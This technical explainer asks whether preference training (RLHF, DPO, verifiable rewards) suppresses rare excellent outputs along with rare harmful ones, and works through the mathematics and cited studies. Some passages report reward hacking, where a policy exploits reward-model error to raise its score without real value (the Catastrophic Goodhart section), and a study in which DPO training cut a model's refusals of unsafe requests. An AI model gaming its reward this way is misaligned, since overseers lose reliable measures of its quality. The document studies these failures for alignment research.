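# Does preference training suppress rare high-value outputs along with rare harmful ones?

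## Preference training, and why rare outputs matter

In preference training, developers push a language model towards answers that people prefer, as judged by people or sometimes by another AI model. It comes after the model has learned to write by predicting text, and it is a large part of why chat assistants answer questions helpfully and decline some dangerous requests. OpenAI put its language model GPT-3 through a full recipe of this kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that labellers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and that the new model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful.

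Models with this training also tend to give answers that resemble one another. Most strange answers are bad, so training that makes strange answers rarer will usually help. But it may also make the few very good ones rarer, such as a hypothesis nobody had thought of or a proof by an unexpected route. Preference training could make a model's outputs less varied, its best outputs rarer, or its worst outputs rarer, and evidence for one of these effects is not enough to establish the others.

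### From predicted text to preferred answers

A language model defines a probability distribution over text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The product of the probabilities along the way is the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

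$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. A few answers are likely and most are very unlikely, and a user who asks the same question a thousand times draws a thousand samples from that distribution. Training changes these probabilities, and because they always sum to 1, making some answers more likely makes others less likely.

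Pretraining sets the first version of the distribution. The model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the models with all their data and intermediate versions. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the large base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

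Developers next use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with example answers and continue the same next-token training on them, usually scoring the model only on the answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by their labellers. Recent recipes use a million examples or more, mostly text from other models. SFT narrows the distribution of the model's outputs before developers use any preference data, because the model learns to imitate one register and one format instead of the whole web.

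Then developers collect comparisons, because people often find it easier to rank answers than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such an open-ended task, but the preferred answer still often depended on who was judging. Labellers can reward only the answers they see, and an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never turn up among nine samples.

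A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is a language model whose last layer returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, and the usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. This loss is only about 0.05 at a gap of 3, so a pair in which a superb answer beats a poor one does little to separate superb answers from good ones. Separating them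 requires pairs that compare a superb answer with a good one.

The scores also track approval, which is not quite the same as quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people judging summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of answers that score well. Left alone, this would drag the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a cost for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

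$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL penalty. When $\beta$ is small, the reward dominates. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used $\beta=0.05$. At that value, an answer that has become ten times as likely as under the reference model is penalised by about 0.12 points of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by stopping the model from collapsing onto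 single high-reward answers. But the reference model is normally the SFT model, so the penalty protects the variety that remains after SFT, not variety that the base model had and SFT removed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution, which lets them write the reward in terms of the trained model itself, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the extra term and leaves a loss that depends only on the two models and a pair of answers, $y_w$ (preferred) and $y_l$ (rejected):

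$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The probabilities of answers that appear in no pair change only indirectly.

### Rewards from a checker

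Much of the evidence about rare outputs comes from a different kind of training, on verifiable rewards, which uses a program or an answer key to set the reward. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, while scoring an answer for the sum of the primes below 20 means checking whether the final number is 77. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, with reward 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise.

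With verifiable rewards, a correct solution that uses an unusual method earns the same full reward as the textbook solution, whereas a human judge might mark it down for being hard to follow. Verifiable rewards can still narrow a model, because once one method reliably gives the right answer, keeping a second method doesn't increase the reward.

Current models usually get both preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its recipe is public. Its "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and about 105,000 prompts in a final stage with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. If rare correct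 answers disappear during that final stage, preference training is not the obvious cause, because the reward has a different source and no KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot separate the effects of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues also trained "RL-Zero" versions by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, so verifiable rewards can be studied without SFT or DPO.

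### Two tails

Let $q(x,y)$ be the quality of an answer and $h(x,y)$ the harm it does. The upper tail is the set of rare outputs of exceptionally high value, and the harmful tail is the set of rare outputs that do serious harm. The size of each is a probability of crossing a threshold:

$$U(\tau)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\big(q(x,y)>\tau\big),\qquad H(\eta)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\big(h(x,y)>\eta\big)$$

Semantic diversity is how much sampled answers to one prompt differ in meaning rather than wording. Kirk and colleagues measure it by sampling 16 answers, converting each into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaging how dissimilar the vectors are. This measure doesn't account for correctness, so a model can score well even if all 16 answers are wrong.

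Two further measures describe what a user gets from repeated sampling. Where answers are simply right or wrong and each sample is right with probability $p$, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right. Where quality comes in degrees, best-of-k is the expected quality of the best of $k$ samples:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{best-of-}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le k} q(x,y_i)\Big]$$

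At $k=1$ both reduce to the ordinary average. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two models with the same average reward can differ widely in how often they produce exceptional outputs. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Both average 0.5, but the best of ten samples is still 0.5 for the first model and averages about 0.999 for the second.

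Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all $k$-sized subsets of the samples that contain at least one success. The obvious shortcut of putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives estimates that are consistently too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. With 50 passes in 200 samples, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is already above 0.94. The formula needs $n$ to be at least $k$, so measuring pass@10,000 takes 10,000 samples or more for every problem.

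For harm, the matching quantity is the chance of at least one bad output across many different queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability $p_i$ of query $i$ as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One sample from each of $n$ queries then produces at least one instance with probability

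$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every $p_i$ is the same, this is the pass@k formula. The same arithmetic applies to rare successes and rare failures, but they differ in what has to happen afterwards.

A rare good answer is useful only if someone draws enough samples to get it and can then recognise it. Suppose its probability is one in 10,000. A person who asks once will almost certainly get an ordinary answer. A mathematician who draws 50,000 samples has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one good answer, and can use a proof checker to discard the rest. Without the checker, the good answer would go unnoticed among the others. A test suite, a reward model or a patient person can also act as the selector, but a poor selector can miss the best answers even when the distribution has a fat upper tail.

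A harmful answer can do damage the first time it appears, even if nobody is looking for it. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, and that for the most serious risks a single failure can be catastrophic. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each query, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, but ten million queries will produce it about ten times.

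The asymmetry has limits. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison also has to pick out the answer that works, and may be sampling repeatedly on purpose. And people can reuse a good proof indefinitely, so one success in 50,000 tries may be enough.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose, unrealistically, that an answer's quality is a single number and follows a normal distribution. Before training, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. After training, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the typical answer is better and answers vary less in quality.

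Outputs below −3 almost disappear, falling from about 1 in 740 to under 1 in $10^{15}$. Outputs above +3 also become rarer, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 31,600, a factor of about 43, even though the average rose. Getting a 50% chance of at least one output above +3 takes about 510 samples before training and about 21,900 after.

Where the bar sits makes a big difference. At +2 the two models are level, each clearing it about once in 44 samples. Below +2 the trained model clears the bar more often, and above it the untrained one does. Best-of-k has a similar crossover:

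| Samples drawn (k) | Best of k before training | Best of k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| 28 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.62 |

Assuming a selector that always finds the best answer, the trained model's best answer is better than the untrained model's for up to about 28 samples, and worse beyond that. Someone who reads only one answer would therefore reasonably choose the trained model, while someone who can check a thousand would reasonably choose the untrained one.

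The narrower spread causes the loss at the top. If the mean had risen to 1 and the spread had stayed at 1, outputs above +3 would have become about 17 times more common, and outputs below −3 would still have become 43 times rarer. But narrowing does not always cause a loss. With the spread halved and the mean at 1.5, outputs above +3 would be as common as before training, and with the mean at 2 they would be about 17 times more common. A drop in variety is therefore weak evidence about the upper tail unless someone also measures how much average quality rose.

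The quality of real outputs is not normally distributed. A proof is either valid or invalid, a story has several merits that do not combine neatly into a single score, and training can remove one kind of answer while leaving the others alone. The tails of a normal distribution also shrink extremely fast, so figures like 43 and $10^{15}$ depend more on the assumed distribution than on anything about language models.

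Value and harm are also separate scales. Clear, correct instructions for making a nerve agent are an excellent answer to the question but dangerous to give out, while a dull answer is poor but harmless. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem and had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Training can therefore remove harmful answers without affecting rare high-value ones, and can also reduce those high-value answers without making anyone safer.

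## Theory: what the training objective does to rare outputs

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution that gives the new probability of every possible answer, however rare. The solution assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training continues until no further improvement is possible. Real training meets neither condition, which matters a lot for rare outputs.

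### The exact optimum

Both parts of the objective are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one average. Leaving the prompt out of the notation:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, fixes that:

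$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the optimum this way in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, earlier interpreted the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence.

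Dividing by the old probability shows who gains and who loses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\beta\log Z}{\beta}\right)$$

An answer becomes more likely exactly when its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$. This threshold is the same for every answer to a prompt, however rare, so rarity alone does not make an answer lose probability. The threshold is near the reference model's average reward when $\beta$ is large and moves towards the highest available reward as $\beta$ shrinks.

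Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers to a question are decent and get a reward of 1, and nearly all the rest are poor and get 0. Two excellent answers each have a probability of one in a million. The reward model correctly scores one of them above the decent answers, at 1.5, but gives the other 0.5 because it is unusual.

| β | Bar (β log Z) | Recognised excellent answer | Misjudged excellent answer |
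|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1 in 570,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 130 million |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 0.02 | 1.22 | almost certain | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

A rare harmful answer that scored 0.5 would fall just as far as the misjudged excellent one, because the formula adjusts each answer's probability only by its score. So at the optimum, whether rare excellent answers become more likely depends on the reward model. A reward model that marks down unfamiliar text (typicality bias) would push unusual answers below the score needed to gain probability. In the last row, where $\beta=0.02$, the recognised answer gains so much probability that the decent ones fall from 90% to about 1 in 80,000.

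Mathematically, preference training can make rare harmful outputs less likely without doing the same to rare high-value ones. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never use a curse word. The ideal system sets the probability of every answer containing a curse word to zero and scales up the rest proportionally. If 1% of answers contained one, every other answer becomes about 1% more likely, including the rarest and best.

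### Small gaps, large ratios

Comparing two answers makes $Z$ cancel. GX-Chen and colleagues write the result as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.001$ produces the higher-reward answer $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as often as the other. This value of $\beta$ is reportedly common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that judges prefer the higher-reward answer only 52.5% of the time, so the optimal policy turns a slight preference into near certainty. At $\beta=0.05$, the same gap gives a factor of only 7.4.

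This sensitivity can also help a rare answer, which becomes more likely than a common one once its reward is higher by more than $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was before training. For an answer that starts a million times rarer, the reward has to be about 0.69 higher at $\beta=0.05$ but only 0.014 higher at $\beta=0.001$. A weak penalty therefore suits someone who wants one excellent answer and trusts the reward model. It is bad for keeping several good answers, unless their rewards are almost identical.

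If two answers earn the same reward, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was before training, at any $\beta$. This is usually the case with verifiable rewards. If an unusual valid proof was a thousand times rarer than the textbook proof before training, it is still a thousand times rarer at the optimum.

But the unusual proof does become more likely in absolute terms. If a fraction $p$ of the reference model's answers are correct, the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, which approaches $1/p$ as $\beta$ shrinks. This factor is at most 100 on a problem the reference model solves 1% of the time, and about 1.1 on one it solves 90% of the time. So with an accurate checker, no correct answer becomes rarer at the exact optimum, and pass@k on that prompt cannot fall. If pass@k falls in an experiment with such a checker, the cause must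 be something that the exact optimum leaves out.

### Why maximising reward favours what is already common

Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it comes from the objective, not from a bad reward model or poor exploration. Any probability placed on a lower-scoring answer reduces the expected reward. If several answers tie for the highest score, every way of dividing probability among them gives the same expected reward, so the split depends on the path that training takes.

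Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that path for a simplified model that picks one outcome from a list. The model converts a raw score for each outcome into a probability with the softmax function, and training moves the scores continuously in the direction that raises average reward. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Then

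$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Training scales each outcome's update by the outcome's probability. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 60%. The more common correct answer starts out 3 times as likely as the other. Under the equation, it becomes about 24 times as likely by the time the model is right 99% of the time, and 74 times as likely at 99.9%. The less common answer's probability rises slightly at first, then falls to about 4% and 1.3% at those two points. The KL-penalised optimum with a small $\beta$ would have raised it to 25%.

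The objective that Sinha and colleagues analyse contains no KL term, so their claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation goes too far. Adding a KL term creates a pull back towards the old ratio, and $\pi^*$ is the point where this pull balances the push. But the pull is proportional to $\beta$ and weakens as the losing answer becomes rare, so a model trained with a small $\beta$ can lose an answer early and take very long to get it back.

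An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is consistent with this account. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, and gave full reward for either. The exact optimum keeps the two numbers in their original proportions. Over a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, but some settled on 2, which a rule that preserves the original ratio cannot produce. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction to the reward called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), and Sinha and colleagues propose one called inverse probability scaling.

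### Best-of-n and quantilizers

The KL penalty is based on the average change in log-probability, so it doesn't cap how much more likely any one answer can become. In the table above, the recognised answer became about 24,000 times more likely at $\beta=0.05$. Two other ways of improving on a reference model do cap this increase.

Best-of-n selection draws $n$ answers from the reference model and returns the one that scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each answer, assuming no ties:

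$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a sampled answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely, however high its score, because the procedure can return $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ draws, and the probability of that is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

For a rare answer, the factor is close to $nF^{n-1}$. With $n=100$, a rare answer becomes more likely only if it ranks in about the top 4.5%, and one at the median becomes about $10^{28}$ times less likely. A rare answer can therefore become at most 100 times more likely, but there is no comparable limit on how much less likely it can become if the reward model scores it too low.

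Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. The returned answer beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. At $n=100$, the divergence is at most 3.6 and the win rate at most 99%. Typical quality can therefore be close to its maximum while a one-in-a-million discovery appears in no more than one in 10,000 returned answers.

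Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a related rule, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=0.01$ it samples from the best 1%, so no action becomes more than $1/q=100$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, states that the quantilizer's expected harm is likewise at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, even if the utility function overlooks the harm. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *when to use quantilization*, explains that this guarantee is attractive because a teacher may forget to list some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes they often make.

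The same bound applies to discoveries. If the base distribution contains a disaster once in a billion actions and a breakthrough once in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer produces the disaster at most once in 10 million actions and the breakthrough at most once in 10,000. MIRI likewise describes agents of this kind as reducing both the benefits and the risks. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If 1% of ordinary actions are already disastrous, it offers no protection, because multiplying 1% by 100 allows every action to be disastrous. Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

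### When high scores are mostly error

So far, this section has used the reward as a measure of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) separates the two by writing the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. Its results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

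If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can gain an enormous average score while barely moving from the reference model. Suppose an error larger than $t$ has probability $1/t^3$. A model that gives answers with errors of at least 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers raises its average score by at least 10, for a KL divergence of about 0.02. Errors of at least a million once in every 100,000 answers produce the same gain for a divergence of about 0.0003. The divergence can approach zero while the gain stays the same and the true value of the answers hardly changes. This doesn't work with bell-curve errors, because the reference model's probability of such large errors shrinks so fast that the KL penalty outgrows the gain.

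The same split appears when someone keeps only answers that score above a threshold and steadily raises that threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining answers returns to the reference average, even though their scores are very high. If the error is independent and has a very light tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining answers rises without limit.

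Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for such a large divergence. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely for the models they tested. But their theorem ruling out that case for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of true value, and they say this assumption seems to fail in practice. A reward model that consistently scores unfamiliar answers too low would violate the assumption in a way that harms the upper tail, even if its errors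 were light-tailed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with a limit on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large changes in probability more heavily. The most extreme measure in the family is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases, and a quantilizer caps that same factor. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and that best-of-n scores also remain controlled. Common open reward models often appear light-tailed, so they had to make the rewards in their experiments heavy-tailed artificially. With those rewards, the training reward and the score from a stronger reward model diverged under the KL penalty but stayed better aligned under higher-order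 Rényi penalties.

The optimum under a Rényi limit gives zero probability to every answer that scores below some threshold, so an excellent answer that is mistakenly scored below it can never be sampled. Under a KL penalty, that answer would keep a tiny probability, and someone could in principle find it by drawing very many samples.

### Where DPO departs from the optimum

DPO has the same target $\pi^*$ but trains only on the pairs in its dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that $\pi^*$ minimises the DPO loss, but so do many other models, because the loss is flat over answers the data do not cover. Some of these models give zero probability to a good answer that appears in no pair. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a toy case with three answers in which reinforcement learning with a reward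 model puts all the probability on the first, while some minimisers of the DPO loss give probability to the third, about which the data contain no information. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example in which DPO moves the model in the wrong direction even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and the outcome depends on how often each pair appears.

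A preferred answer can stay rare after training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one only if the reference model did not favour the rejected one too strongly. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the preferred answer can start out at most about 22,000 times rarer than the rejected one. If it is rarer than that, DPO's loss can keep falling while the model still gives the rejected answer more often. The exact optimum also gives the rejected answer more often in this case because, as explained earlier, the preferred answer's lead in reward is too small to offset its rarity. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat this as a difference between DPO and the KL-penalised objective.

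Preference training can also make the preferred answer less likely, a failure called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the two answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst stretch of training, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. They attribute this to pairs whose answers have similar internal representations, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

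Displacement can make harmful answers more common even when training is meant to reduce them, an effect that the formula for $\pi^*$ does not show. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests more often. In some of these pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on a set of unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this drop.

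*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism, which it calls the squeezing effect, that bears more directly on rare answers. When training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, the probability moves mostly to the answer that was already most likely, and nearly all the others become less likely. If four answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, one large training step against the last changes them to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The top answer gains ten percentage points, although the penalised answer had only one to lose. A fifth answer with a probability of one in a million would lose 43% of that probability, whether it was brilliant or dangerous, even though it appeared in no comparison.

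The effect is worst when the compared answers come from people or other models, because the model being trained probably assigns the rejected answer a low probability from the start. Sampling the pairs from the model itself reduces the effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which preferred, rejected and unrelated answers all become less probable, and reproduces it in ordinary logistic regression, so the cause is not specific to language.

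### Stopping early and sampling few answers

Developers stop training long before a model reaches the optimum, so a factor of $10^{43}$ describes the optimum rather than a finished model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on users' prompts with a reward model. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised the average reward from 10.9 to 14.8. A measure of semantic diversity fell modestly, from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error, and the variety of phrases rose.

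Limited sampling changes the prediction for rare outputs more than early stopping does. At the optimum, a one-in-a-million answer that the reward model scores highly can become 24,000 times more likely. But reinforcement learning directly raises an answer's probability only after the model has produced it and the reward model has scored it. If training draws 64 answers to a prompt in total, the chance that this one ever appears is about 1 in 16,000. An answer can lose probability without being sampled, because whenever the sampled answers gain probability, the unsampled ones must lose it. Rare excellent answers therefore tend to become less likely, even though they could become much more likely at the optimum.

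Training misses rare harmful answers in the same way. The exact solution would make a low-scoring, one-in-a-million harmful answer many orders of magnitude less likely, but training never applies that penalty if it never samples the answer. Training affects unsampled answers only through generalisation. Because the same network produces every answer, an update on one also changes the probabilities of similar answers. A rare harmful answer that resembles more common ones will probably become less likely along with them. An unusual proof has fewer similar common answers to raise its probability, and it may resemble failed attempts, which training makes less likely.

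## Studies of preference data and reward models: is rare excellence recognised?

At the exact optimum, a rare answer gains or loses probability according to its score, so a rare excellent answer survives training only if the people and models scoring it recognise its quality. Direct tests are scarce because they require rare excellent answers that somebody has already recognised. Most studies use ordinary pairs of answers or the top few from a large sample.

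### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

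Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that if one answer's tokens are on average 2.7 times as likely as the other's, raters prefer it about 64% of the time.

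Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. If typical text is also clearer or better organised, raters are right to find it more helpful, and some of the estimated bias is a real difference in usefulness.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum turns the bias into an exponent:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

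Equally good answers keep their old proportions when $\gamma$ is 1, its value without the bias. The bias raises $\gamma$ above 1, so common answers gain at the expense of rare ones that are just as good. If one joke starts out three times as likely as another of the same quality, $\gamma=2$ makes it nine times as likely and $\gamma=5$ makes it 243 times as likely.

The estimate $\alpha=0.57$ must be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before it is used in the formula, because it is based on log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, $\alpha$ becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and with $\beta=0.05$, $\gamma$ is only about 1.06. An answer that started out a million times rarer than an equally good one would end up about 2.2 million times rarer. The effect is larger for short texts ($\gamma$ is about 1.6 for a 20-token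 joke) and for weak penalties (about 3.9 for a 200-token answer at $\beta=0.001$). Without the length correction, the formula would give $\gamma=12.4$ at $\beta=0.05$, which would nearly eliminate rare answers.

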